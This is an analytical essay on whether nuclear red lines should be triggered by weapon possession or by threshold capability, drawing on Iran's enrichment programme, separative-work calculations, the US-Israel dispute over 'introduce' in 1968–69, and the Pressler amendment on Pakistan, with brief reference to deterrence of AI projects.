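# Weapon possession versus threshold capability as the trigger of a red line

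## What does a red line need, and what steps lie between a reactor and a bomb?

A red line is a limit that one state declares to another, with a stated or implied response if the other crosses it. The trigger is the observable fact that counts as crossing. A state that wants to keep a rival from acquiring nuclear weapons can choose among several triggers. Altman and Miller, who study how states challenge red lines, name building a weapon, enriching uranium and conducting a nuclear test, and they find almost no academic work on what a state gives up by choosing one over another.

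Two governments can both declare that Iran will not get the bomb but draw their red lines at events years apart. Hymans and Gratias distinguish President Barack Obama's red line, an Iranian nuclear weapon, from that of Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu, an Iranian nuclear weapons capability. They read Netanyahu's position as resting on the unstated premise that a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium is as good as a bomb. Iran's construction of enrichment plants has worried other governments since the early 2000s, yet the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) cites inspectors' reports that Iran still has no viable weapon design. Iran therefore long ago crossed a red line set at the ability to enrich, but has not yet crossed one set at a finished weapon.

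The same choice has come up for artificial intelligence. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, a scheme they named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). That threat also needs a trigger, and Hendrycks has given the example of a fleet of AI systems doing fully automated AI research.

### What a red line needs

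*Refining MAIM* (2025) is a critique of that proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. It takes its terms from general deterrence theory, and they fit the nuclear case equally well. Deterrence means dissuading a rival from an unwanted action by attaching a penalty to it. The threat is the commitment to impose that penalty, and it is effective only if the rival believes the other side is both able and willing to do so.

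Deterrence by denial makes the rival expect the forbidden act to fail, for example through a believable threat to destroy every enrichment plant. Deterrence by punishment uses the threat of a separate harm, such as economic sanctions, that would leave the rival worse off even if the act succeeded.

A threat also needs an assurance, which is a promise to leave the rival alone if it stops short of the line. A rival that expects an attack either way has no reason to stop. If a state carries out its threat against an unfinished weapons programme, the attack is preventive, meaning that it aims to stop the rival from gaining a future capability, not to meet an imminent assault.

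MIRI sets seven conditions for deterrence to succeed. The rival must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the line. The deterring state must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. Its capability and will to carry out its threat must be credible, the threatened penalty must exceed the rival's net gain, and the rival must respond to incentives. The first three conditions depend on where the line is drawn, which for nuclear weapons is partly a question of physics and engineering.

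### From the mine to the warhead

A bomb needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, call producing this material the most difficult step in building a weapon.

The uranium route starts at a mine. A mill concentrates the ore into yellowcake, a solid that is 65 to 85 percent uranium oxide. A conversion plant then turns the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, which is a gas at low temperatures (Arms Control Association, *In Perspective*). Civilian power programs use the same steps, because most reactors run on enriched fuel and enrichment plants need the gas. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states keep material in peaceful use, does not apply its ordinary safeguards to mining or ore processing.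 Its full procedures begin when the uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment.

Enrichment comes next. Natural uranium consists mainly of two isotopes, variants of the element that differ in mass. About 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot do so alone. A centrifuge spins the gas at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more, so the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts toward the wall and the gas near the axis becomes richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas only a little, so engineers connect hundreds or thousands of them in cascades.

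Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, some research reactors use 20 percent, and weapons typically use about 90 percent, which is called weapons-grade. The Federation of American Scientists' *Gas Centrifuge Technology* explains that the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapons material, depending on how operators connect them. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), the physicist John Holdren estimates that about 2,900 modern centrifuges can keep one large power reactor fueled, and that the same machines could enrich enough uranium each year for roughly 15 simple bombs, or twice as many of a more efficient design.

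Even uranium enriched to the top of the range can be used for naval propulsion as well as explosives. The IAEA's comprehensive safeguards agreements allow a state to arrange to take material out of safeguards for this purpose. *Prime Minister Netanyahu’s Red Line on Iran*, published by the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs, reports that Iranian officials have cited submarines and surface ships as a reason to enrich to as high as 90 percent.

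The steps after enrichment have fewer civilian uses. Technicians must turn the gas into metal, then cast and machine the metal into a core. Uranium metal has had a civilian setting, though only at small scale. Iran Watch records that in 2021 Iran reported making 200 grams of uranium metal enriched to 20 percent at a plant for reactor fuel plates. Building a warhead has no civilian use. In a gun-type bomb, such as the one dropped on Hiroshima, a charge drives one piece of uranium into another. An implosion bomb surrounds the core with high explosive that squeezes it evenly from all sides, which takes less uranium and more skill. The last steps are to test the device and fit the warhead to a bomb casing or missile, but a gun-type weapon does not need the test. A red line drawn at a nuclear test therefore fails the first of MIRI's conditions, since a state could own a working bomb without crossing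 it.

In the plutonium route, uranium-238 inside a reactor absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium, which stays in the spent fuel. A reprocessing plant then separates the plutonium from the other, highly radioactive contents. Both stages can serve civilian purposes, since the reactor may generate electricity and the separated plutonium may be reused as reactor fuel. To make a weapon, a state must then turn the plutonium into metal, build a warhead and have a means of delivering it, as with uranium. Holdren considers reprocessing more demanding, more dangerous and harder to conceal than enrichment, and Iran has no reprocessing plant, so the argument over Iran has been almost entirely about uranium.

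### How much material counts

A red line short of a finished weapon usually has to specify an amount of nuclear material. The standard measure is the significant quantity, which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is uranium enriched to 20 percent or more. It takes about 27.8 kg of uranium at 90 percent enrichment, or 41.7 kg at 60 percent, to contain that much uranium-235. For uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, the significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235.

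The IAEA uses the significant quantity to set how often inspectors visit. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that it includes an allowance for material lost in conversion and machining, and is neither the minimum a bomb requires nor a critical mass. The US Department of Energy works with 4 kg of plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Moore estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it adopted the lower figure. The agency is already short of money, so its figure has a budgetary as well as a physical rationale.

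The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes a proposal for a much larger cut, which would reduce the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight and bring the uranium figure close to 3 kg. Iran Watch assumes that each core needs 16 kg of weapons-grade uranium metal, based on a design that has circulated on the nuclear black market and to which Iran has had access. It reports that some experts think 7 kg could be enough for a lower-yield weapon. A trigger set at exactly one significant quantity would leave some room for a capable state to build a small weapon without reaching it.

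### Separative work

The weight of a uranium stockpile is a poor measure of how far a state has progressed toward a bomb. Producing 270 kg of 5 percent uranium takes about as much effort as producing 10 kg of 90 percent uranium. This effort, called separative work, is measured in separative work units (SWU).

An enrichment plant splits a quantity of feed, F, into an enriched product, P, and a depleted remainder called tails, T. Let x be the fraction of uranium-235 in each. No uranium disappears, so F = P + T, and no uranium-235 disappears either, which gives

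F/P = (x_product − x_tails) / (x_feed − x_tails).

The separative work is then

SWU = P·V(x_product) + T·V(x_tails) − F·V(x_feed), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

The value function V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. Separative work is the total value of the two streams that leave the plant minus the value of the stream that enters it.

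A plant that makes 1 kg of 90 percent enriched uranium from natural uranium at 0.7 percent, with tails at 0.3 percent, needs 224.25 kg of feed and leaves 223.25 kg of tails. The value function per kilogram is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.885 for the feed. The separative work is 1.76 + 1,288.44 − 1,095.56, or 194.6 SWU. The same calculation for other products gives the following.

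| Uranium-235 in the product | SWU per kg of uranium | SWU per kg of uranium-235 | Share of the work for 90 percent | Share, counting later losses to tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 4.4 | 125.7 | 58% | 63% |
| 5% | 7.3 | 145.7 | 67% | 71% |
| 20% | 38.7 | 193.4 | 89% | 91% |
| 60% | 126.5 | 210.9 | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| 90% | 194.6 | 216.3 | 100% | 100% |

The two right-hand columns differ because further enrichment leaves some uranium-235 behind. To make 1 kg at 90 percent, which holds 0.9 kg of uranium-235, a plant uses 19.1 kg of 5 percent uranium, which holds 0.954 kg. The work that went into the 0.054 kg left behind also counts as work done, so the share rises from 67 to 71 percent.

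Published figures agree with these. Using an online calculator and the same assumptions about feed and tails, Holdren gets 7.29 SWU for a kilogram at 5 percent and calculates that enriching to 5 percent takes 71 percent of the work needed to reach 93 percent. Iran Watch's table gives 19,463.8 SWU for five weapons made from natural uranium, each using 20 kg of 90 percent uranium, which is again 194.6 SWU per kilogram. The remaining work is 5,987 SWU starting from Iran's 5 percent stock and 560.5 SWU starting from its 60 percent stock, so about 69 and 97 percent of the work is already done. These shares are slightly lower than the ones above because Iran Watch assumes that material enriched "up to" 5 or 60 percent is at 4.5 or 54 percent.

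The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs, explaining the red line that Netanyahu drew in 2012, said that uranium enriched to 3.5 percent was "70 percent of the way there". This widely quoted figure is too high. With tails of 0.3 percent, the share of the work already done is 58 or 63 percent, depending on how it is counted, and 70 percent is closer to the share for uranium enriched to 5 percent. The centre's other figure, that 90 percent of the work is done at 20 percent enrichment, is accurate.

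Enriching uranium from 0.7 to 5 percent takes most of the effort of reaching 90 percent, while going from 60 to 90 takes almost none, because much more material has to pass through the machines at the start. Arms Control Wonk (2010) explains this by counting atoms. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. To reach reactor fuel, a plant removes 860 of the others, which leaves seven in 140. To reach 20 percent, it removes 105 more, leaving seven in 35. To reach roughly 90 percent, it removes only 27 more. This count ignores the uranium-235 that plants lose to tails, but the formula confirms the pattern. Making a kilogram at 90 percent takes 1.5 kg of feed and 4.5 SWU from 60 percent uranium, compared with 224 kg and 194.6 SWU from natural uranium.

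A state in a hurry can further reduce the work of the last enrichment stage by leaving more uranium-235 in the tails. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that producing Iran's 60 percent stock took 55,330 SWU and that enriching it to 90 percent would take only 564. For the 440.9 kg that the IAEA attributes to Iran at 60 percent, the formula gives about 1,330 SWU with tails of 0.3 percent and 564 with tails of 20 percent. The richer tails cut the work by more than half but reduce the yield of weapons-grade uranium from 293 kg to 252 kg.

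### Breakout time and what it leaves out

Breakout time is the time from a decision to build until a state has enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Analysts estimate it by dividing the remaining separative work, measured in separative work units (SWU), by the plant's annual capacity. Producing one significant quantity of uranium at 90 percent enrichment takes about 5,400 SWU from natural uranium, 1,540 from a 5 percent stock and 126 from a 60 percent stock. Holdren cites estimates of 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year for Iran's capacity before the strikes of June 2025. At 60,000 SWU a year, breakout would take 33 days from natural uranium, nine days from the 5 percent stock and less than one day from the 60 percent stock. These are minimum times because they assume that every centrifuge works on the one task and that reconnecting cascades takes no time. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's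 May 2025 estimate of "probably less than one week" is compatible with them.

A much smaller hidden plant would still produce weapons material quickly if it started with highly enriched uranium. Iran Watch calculates that 3,132 centrifuges could make enough material for five weapons in 15 days from uranium enriched to 60 percent, but would need 153 days from 5 percent uranium and 496 days from natural uranium. These times don't include building the plant.

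Breakout time can therefore change a great deal while the number of centrifuges stays the same. The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 agreement that restricted Iran's programme, capped both the stock, at 300 kg of gas enriched to 3.67 percent, and enrichment capacity, so that breakout at Iran's declared plants would take at least a year. Jon Wolfsthal, who served on the National Security Council under Obama, has written that the year was meant to leave time for an international response.

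The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, a guide to breakout calculations, stresses that breakout time covers producing enough uranium hexafluoride gas for one bomb, not building the bomb. The gas still has to be converted to metal, which the IAEA expects to take one to three weeks for highly enriched uranium compounds, assuming that all the equipment exists and the rest of the device is finished. Without that assumption, estimates vary. In 2022, a State Department official estimated that weaponization would take about a year. In 2023, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress it would take "several months" but did not explain his assumptions. Holdren reports a range from a month to a year, and Iran Watch cites pre-strike estimates of up to two years.

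A state can work on the warhead while its centrifuges run, so the time to a first bomb depends on whichever task takes longer. According to the Congressional Research Service, when negotiators concluded the JCPOA, US intelligence estimated that weaponization would take a year, and breakout was also held at a year, so the total was about a year. Breakout later fell to a week, but if weaponization still took a year, the first bomb was still about a year away. Nearly all of the remaining work would then take place in laboratories, which outsiders struggle to monitor, rather than in large enrichment halls.

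Breakout estimates can also overstate the time a state needs to make a bomb, because they take 90 percent uranium as the goal, although 60 percent uranium can already explode. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Entering Dangerous, Uncharted Waters* calls the belief that Iran would need 90 percent a common fallacy. Holdren cites unclassified calculations that using the same mass of 60 percent uranium in a simple implosion design would cut the yield from 10–15 kilotons to 2.5–4. A state content with such a weapon would need no further enrichment, so breakout time in the strict sense would be irrelevant. The estimates also assume that a state would enrich uranium at its declared plants, whereas the US government long thought that Iran would more probably use secret ones. The Congressional Research Service concludes that breakout does not accurately measure Iran's weapons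 capability, and quotes a State Department official who called it a useful metric for negotiators and "an important political yardstick".

### Where the triggers sit

Three triggers recur in the nuclear debate. The earliest is latent capability, the technical means to build a weapon without having built one, which covers a wide range of progress toward a bomb. The Council on Foreign Relations has described the strictest version, under which Iran crossed the line simply by learning to enrich uranium. Under a looser version, a country crosses the line when it becomes a threshold state, able to build a weapon soon after deciding to. The strictest version would also apply to Japan, which by the figures in the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* has installed newer centrifuges with a capacity of about 75,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, within the range of the estimates for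 Iran before June 2025. The second trigger is enriched material, which has to be defined by both quantity and enrichment percentage, and the percentage largely determines how much work remains. The last is possession of a finished weapon, whether or not its owner has tested or announced it.

| Trigger | Event that crosses the line | Enrichment work already done | Still ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent capability | The state can run an enrichment or reprocessing plant | None at first; 67 to 71% for any stock at 5% | Weapons-grade material, metal, warhead, delivery |
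| Enriched material | The state holds a named quantity at a named level | 89 to 91% at 20%; about 98% at 60% | The last enrichment, if the design needs it; metal, warhead, delivery |
| Weapon | The state completes a working device | All that the design needs | Delivery, and a test if the design calls for one |

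## What does a line drawn at the weapon itself forbid?

President Obama gave the possession trigger its best-known wording on 4 March 2012, in a speech to AIPAC, the American pro-Israel lobby. He rejected containment, which would mean accepting an Iranian bomb and deterring its use, and said his policy was "to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon", by force if necessary. The White House transcript, *President Obama at 2012 AIPAC Policy Conference* (2012), contains no enrichment level, uranium quantity or deadline. According to ProPublica's *Reading Guide* to that year's presidential candidates, Obama had made the commitment in public at least 20 times since 2008, and he refused to set a hard line short of a completed weapon.

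### The case for waiting

In the speech, Obama listed three dangers: a weapon might reach terrorists, neighbouring states would want their own, and Iran and its proxies would grow bolder. All three come from a bomb, so a line drawn at the bomb forbids what people fear. The political scientist Jacques Hymans makes a similar point in *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?* (2010). He argues that acquiring even a small arsenal is a revolutionary act in international politics, and that this is why scholars study why states "go nuclear" but not why they "go aircraft carrier".

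A possession line also leaves civilian work lawful. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) gives Iran a right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and ProPublica notes that this involves most of the same steps as a weapons programme. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton told a House committee in March 2011 that Iran could have a right to enrich uranium under strict conditions and inspections. The United States could therefore offer Iran an assurance, because Iran could obey the American line without closing any plants. A line at the ability to enrich would have required Iran to give up something it already had.

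The third argument is that an attack before Iran decided to build a bomb might destroy a programme that was never going to produce a weapon, or might provoke the decision to build one. Obama maintained that Iran had not made that decision and, as CBS News' *Comparing the candidates' views on Iran* reports, that it would still need a year or more to build a bomb after enriching enough uranium. Thielmann's *How did the Candidates Differ on Iran?*, an analysis for the Arms Control Association, describes a near consensus among experts that an attack short of invasion and occupation would bring about a nuclear-armed Iran. Obama told AIPAC that the problem would only truly end when Iran's government chose to forsake nuclear weapons.

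However, a threat to prevent Iran from ever having a bomb must be carried out before the bomb exists, so crossing the line cannot itself be the signal to act. Thielmann argues that the practical question for Obama was which Iranian actions would show that Tehran had decided to build a bomb. He suggests that these might include diverting enriched uranium from declared plants, expelling inspectors, withdrawing from the NPT, or testing a device. Obama did not publicly choose among them. His opponent, Mitt Romney, adopted the wording "nuclear weapons capability", and Eliot Cohen, a Romney adviser, explained that Romney would not accept an Iran "one screwdriver's turn away" from a weapon.

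### Parts, tests and announcements

A red line drawn at the weapon itself has to define what counts as having one. Levite and Dalton's *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* quotes Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, who compared his country's achievements to car parts. Iran had made the gearbox and the engine, he said, "but each one serves its own purpose". A state that has every part of a bomb but hasn't put them together has no bomb in the literal sense, yet it may need only hours to assemble one. It is also unclear whether an assembled but untested device counts, or an arsenal that its owner won't acknowledge.

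A state's own claims are no guide to whether it has nuclear weapons. *After Fission* (2026), a book on disputed nuclear status, opens with President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad declaring in February 2010 that Iran was a "nuclear state" because its scientists could enrich uranium to 20 percent. Israel has never officially admitted to having nuclear weapons, though most experts credit it with a large and sophisticated arsenal.

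Israel's position grew out of a dispute with the United States over the word "introduce". From 1965 Israel promised not to be the first power in the Middle East to introduce nuclear weapons. In a 1966 conversation recorded in Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, the US Secretary of State remarked that this promise might still allow a situation "somewhat akin to eight months of pregnancy".

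In the autumn of 1968, Israel wanted to buy 50 F-4 Phantom jets. Paul Warnke, the assistant secretary of defense who handled the sale, proposed that Israel promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons without American knowledge or consent. He also wanted inspections twice a year and Israel's signature on the NPT. Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's ambassador, answered that he had not come to "mortgage the sovereignty of the State of Israel" for 50 planes. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Warnke replied that the contract let Washington cancel the sale in "unusual and compelling circumstances", and that an Israeli nuclear weapons programme would qualify.

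The two men then tried to define "introduce". The historians William Burr and Avner Cohen (2014), who edited the declassified papers, report that Rabin offered what he called a personal view, that a state introduces nuclear weapons when it tests one or officially acknowledges having one. Warnke held that possessing all the physical components was enough. President Lyndon Johnson told Warnke to back off, and when the governments exchanged letters to complete the sale, each kept its own definition. Warnke's letter, which the Jewish Virtual Library reproduces, set the American line at "physical possession and control of nuclear arms". That wording covers a secret, untested bomb, but it is less clear about an unassembled one than his earlier definition was.

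By February 1969 Warnke had concluded that Israel was for all practical purposes a nuclear weapons state, and he urged the new administration of Richard Nixon to press it to stop. In July American officials asked Rabin for an assurance that "not introduce" meant "not possess". The State Department's *Israel's Nuclear Program* (1969), a memorandum to Nixon, records that Rabin brought his government's reply on 15 October and framed it in the language of the NPT. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that has both built and exploded a bomb, so an Israeli promise in those terms did not rule out an untested weapon.

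Meanwhile, Washington had begun to find the looser reading useful. Kissinger (1969), in *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'*, reasoned that the United States would prefer Israel not to have the weapons but could not control the programme, and perhaps did not want to try. It might at least persuade Israel to keep quiet, since the international implications "are not triggered until it becomes public knowledge". He also listed the objection that the United States would be delivering the jets while ignoring what it knew, a record that would be hard to defend. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, called failing to press Israel "a conspiracy". Nixon nonetheless declined to use the jets as leverage. He met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone on 26 September 1969, and Burr and Cohen know of no record in either country's archives of what the two leaders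 agreed.

Israel had strong reasons to prefer Rabin's definition. More surprisingly, the United States, which had insisted on possession, ended up acting as if publicity were the trigger. A government that does not want to impose a penalty benefits from a definition under which the penalty is not yet due.

### "Manufacture" in the NPT

The NPT uses two criteria. Article II forbids states without nuclear weapons to manufacture or otherwise acquire them. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. A party that secretly builds a bomb therefore breaks Article II even if it never detonates the bomb, though it does not become a nuclear-weapon state under Article IX. Israel never joined the treaty, so neither article binds it.

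The NPT does not define "manufacture", and some analysts read its ban broadly. Hymans traces their reasoning to the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who argued in 1979 that a government that could use a nuclear explosive within days or hours already had nuclear weapons in operational terms. Henry Sokolski and colleagues later argued that if inspectors cannot give timely warning before a state turns its fissile material into bombs, the treaty must forbid acquiring a significant quantity of such material, and perhaps also the plants that can quickly produce that much.

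Hymans rejects counting material as a weapon because doing so overlooks the engineering and management needed to turn one into the other. Hymans also argues that outsiders can only guess at the size of a hidden stock, which invites political abuse like that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Counting material may also make proliferation more attractive. If a stock of plutonium is enough to count as a nuclear power, weak states may try to become one with little effort, and a state such as Japan may find that others have already made the decision to go nuclear on its behalf.

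Hymans would keep the first nuclear test as the usual marker of possession, because an explosion that releases kilotons of energy is hard to dispute. He concedes that a test is an imperfect sign, since a gun-type bomb does not need one, and India needed at least another year of work after its 1998 tests before it had a usable force. A test can also be inconclusive. India's 1974 explosion, at perhaps 2 to 4 kilotons, disappointed its scientists, and Hymans notes that yields below about 6 kilotons have tended to raise technical doubts.

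Hymans counts ten states as having crossed the line, and at least seven of them tested before putting weapons into service. Israel and Pakistan apparently did not, and the evidence on South Africa is disputed. He suggests that programmes under military control are more likely to skip the test, since an untested arsenal preserves surprise. He would add a caveat to the non-nuclear status of any such programme that has enough fissile material. As he acknowledges, his suggestion about military control is more a hypothesis than a finding, because there are only ten cases and some are hard to classify.

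Applied to the three doubtful cases, the definitions give different answers.

| Definition of having a weapon | All the parts, unassembled | Assembled, untested and secret | Untested but officially acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnke in conversation: all physical components | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warnke's letter: physical possession and control of nuclear arms | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Rabin: a test or official acknowledgement | No | No | Yes |
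| NPT Article II: manufacture or acquisition | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Hymans: a test, or incontrovertible evidence of an untested arsenal in service | No | Only with such evidence | Only with such evidence |

### A possession trigger written into law

In 1985 the US Congress made aid to Pakistan legally conditional on Pakistan not possessing a nuclear weapon. The Symington amendment of 1976 had set the line at enrichment for weapons. President Jimmy Carter cut off aid under that amendment in 1979, after the discovery of Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan to pass aid to the Afghan resistance, so the Reagan administration worked with Congress to obtain a five-year waiver of the amendment.

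The new condition, named after Senator Larry Pressler, allowed military equipment and technology to go to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not "possess" a nuclear explosive device and that American assistance would significantly reduce the risk that it would come to possess one. *The correct narrative on Pressler*, an article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, calls the first requirement factual and the second a matter of judgement. It argues that the amendment favoured continued aid, and the wording supports this reading. Congress had moved the line from enrichment, which Pakistan had already begun, to a device that it had not yet been shown to have.

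American intelligence knew a good deal about Pakistan's nuclear programme by then. In July 1982 Reagan sent General Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to Pakistan's ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq. According to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, Walters told Zia that Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" about the activities of Pakistan's representatives. In a message quoted by Dawn, Walters reported that Zia either did not know or was "the most superb and patriotic liar I have ever met". A State Department memo of June 1983, described by the Los Angeles Times (1992) after its release, shows that officials already knew of an active weapons project.

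The sharpest test came in July 1987, when US authorities arrested Arshed Pervez, a Pakistani national. He had tried to buy maraging steel, a strong alloy suited to centrifuges, and beryllium for the part of a bomb that supplies its first neutrons. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) documents the argument within the government. Zia had promised Reagan to keep enrichment below 5 percent, but in August Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, told him that Kahuta had enriched uranium above 90 percent, a charge Zia laughed off.

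Secretary of State George Shultz advised Reagan to certify anyway. Kenneth Adelman, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked him on 21 November to delay, to keep pressure on Pakistan. Reagan certified on 17 December that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. On the same day a jury convicted Pervez on five of eight counts. A separate law, the Solarz amendment, required the US to cut off aid over illegal procurement of this kind. Reagan invoked it in January 1988 and immediately waived it.

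The State Department feared that cutting aid would weaken Reagan's position with Moscow while talks on Afghanistan were at a critical stage. Reagan also argued that aid was the best way to dissuade Pakistan from building a bomb, which was the judgement the second certification required. The possession test made both arguments easier to sustain. Reagan had to certify that there was no device, and neither weapons-grade uranium nor a shopping list for bomb parts is a device. Evidence of a weapons project therefore does not by itself prove that he certified falsely, though the Los Angeles Times called the continued aid an apparent violation of the law. The second certification is harder to defend, since the programme had kept advancing while the aid continued.

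President George H. W. Bush stopped certifying that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device in October 1990, soon after the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan. The timing makes it hard to tell how much the decision reflected what Washington had learned about Pakistan and how much it reflected a reduced need for Pakistan's help. Most aid and arms sales ended, and the United States withheld 28 F-16 fighters that Pakistan had ordered. In June 1995, Senator Pressler told his colleagues that the planes were still undelivered (Congressional Record, 1995). Congress relaxed the restrictions in early 1996, and in May 1998 Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, days after India. The law did impose its penalty when the president could no longer certify, but by then Pakistan's programme had already passed the point the law was meant to protect, and the penalty did not reverse the programme.

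### If the weapon protects its owner

A nuclear-armed state cannot easily prevent a loss of aid, but it can respond to the threat of an air attack by threatening to use its bomb in reply. The government that drew the line may then find its own threat too dangerous to carry out. The main objection to waiting for possession is therefore that the threat of attack loses credibility at the moment the rival crosses the line.

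North Korea is the usual example. Hymans recounts that a US intelligence estimate of November 1993 put the chance that it had one or two nuclear weapons at better than even, and that by 2002 the CIA was telling Congress without qualification that it had them. Prominent liberal and neoconservative analysts agreed that the supposed weapons helped explain why the United States attacked Iraq in 2003 and left North Korea alone. North Korea conducted its first nuclear test in October 2006, and the United States did not attack. In 2018 an American president met Kim Jong-un in Singapore, and Mishra (2020), in *Toward a Nuclear Recognition Threshold*, asks whether such summits amount to recognising North Korea as a nuclear-weapon state.

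North Korea's 2006 device yielded less than a kiloton, the weakest first test on record, and Hymans concludes that the country was still not a nuclear weapon state. Documents it handed over in 2008 reportedly indicate that it had removed no plutonium from its reactor before 1992, contrary to the American estimates. If its bombs deterred an attack in 2003, they did so before anyone had shown that they worked, and perhaps before they existed. That strengthens the objection in one respect, because a state may only need others to believe it has a weapon. But it also weakens the case for treating fissile material as a bomb, since that practice had led American officials to conclude that North Korea had weapons. An earlier threat would also have been hard to keep. Trita Parsi, who wrote a book on Obama's diplomacy with Iran, told ProPublica that with a line like Obama's the United States "would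 have gone to war with North Korea".

Defenders of a possession line reply that the last steps to a weapon leave detectable signs. Hymans considers a secret test no longer feasible, because monitors detected even the feeble explosion of 2006. He adds that US intelligence learned of the untested Israeli and Pakistani weapons very shortly after those states put them into service. That is too late for a threat of force, so the reply depends on signs that appear before a bomb is finished, such as diverted uranium, expelled inspectors or purchases of warhead parts. Pakistan's attempt to buy beryllium in 1987, three years before the cut-off, was such a sign. The United States detected it and prosecuted the buyer, but still certified Pakistan.

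## Where did Netanyahu draw the line in 2012?

On 27 September 2012, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu held up a cartoon of a bomb at the UN General Assembly and drew a thick red line on it at a mark labelled 90 percent. The marks showed Iran's progress toward the material for a first bomb, but some news organisations mistook the 90 percent for an enrichment level, which would have put the line at making weapons-grade uranium. Netanyahu drew the line earlier, before Iran completed its stock of medium-enriched uranium (enriched to about 20 percent).

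### What the drawing showed

Netanyahu (2012), in *PM Netanyahu Speech to the UN General Assembly in New York*, said that Iran had to accumulate enough low-enriched uranium, then enough medium-enriched uranium, and finally enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. He said Iran had finished the first stage, which put it "70% of the way there", and would finish the second by the following spring or summer. He placed the red line "before Iran completes the second stage of nuclear enrichment necessary to make a bomb". The number 90 appeared on his cardboard diagram, but he never said it aloud. The United Nations summary of the speech puts the line in the same place.

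The German broadcaster DW reported in *Israel draws Iranian red line* (2012) that Netanyahu expected Iran to reach 70 percent enrichment by the next summer and 90 percent shortly afterwards. VOA (2012), the US government's international broadcaster, reported him as saying that enrichment was "already beyond the 70 percent level". Iran had declared nothing close to that. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2012), an inspection report issued four weeks before the speech, lists only two enriched products from Iran's declared plants, gas at up to 5 percent and gas at up to 20 percent. Goldman's ABC News report, *Iran Could Have Nukes by Next Summer, Netanyahu Warns U.N* (2012), was more accurate, saying that Iran was 70 percent of the way to a bomb and that the world had to stop it before it completed another 20. This was still slightly too broad, because the drawing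 showed how full the bomb was of enriched uranium, and Netanyahu discussed the detonator separately.

The mistaken red line, at 90 percent enrichment, would have been far more permissive because Iran could have stockpiled any amount of uranium at 20 or even 60 percent. Netanyahu's words were fairly exact, but his drawing was easy to misread, which matters because a threat works only if the rival knows where the line is.

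The marks at 70 and 90 percent are close to the shares of enrichment effort, or separative work, that a state has completed once its uranium reaches 5 and 20 percent enrichment. Arms Control Wonk's *Bibi's Bomb* (2012), an anonymous guest post written within days of the speech, explained them this way and blamed the press for not trying to understand. The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison gave the same explanation in the Belfer Center's *Did Bibi's Bomb Bomb*. Dore Gold, president of the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs and a former foreign policy adviser to Netanyahu, came closest to confirming it. He wrote in an article for the center that Netanyahu used the figure of 70 percent because low enrichment takes that share of the energy needed for weapons-grade uranium. The explanation is very probably right, but it is not official because Netanyahu did not define the percentages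 in the speech.

### The argument for a line at uranium

Netanyahu compared a nuclear weapon to gunpowder and a fuse. The gunpowder is enriched uranium, which takes many years to make and requires thousands of centrifuges in large industrial plants that he called "visible" and "still vulnerable". The fuse is the detonator. He said Iran could make one in under a year, perhaps in a few months, in a workshop the size of a classroom, and could assemble the warhead in another small building that nobody was likely to find. He concluded that enrichment plants were "the only nuclear installations that we can definitely see and credibly target".

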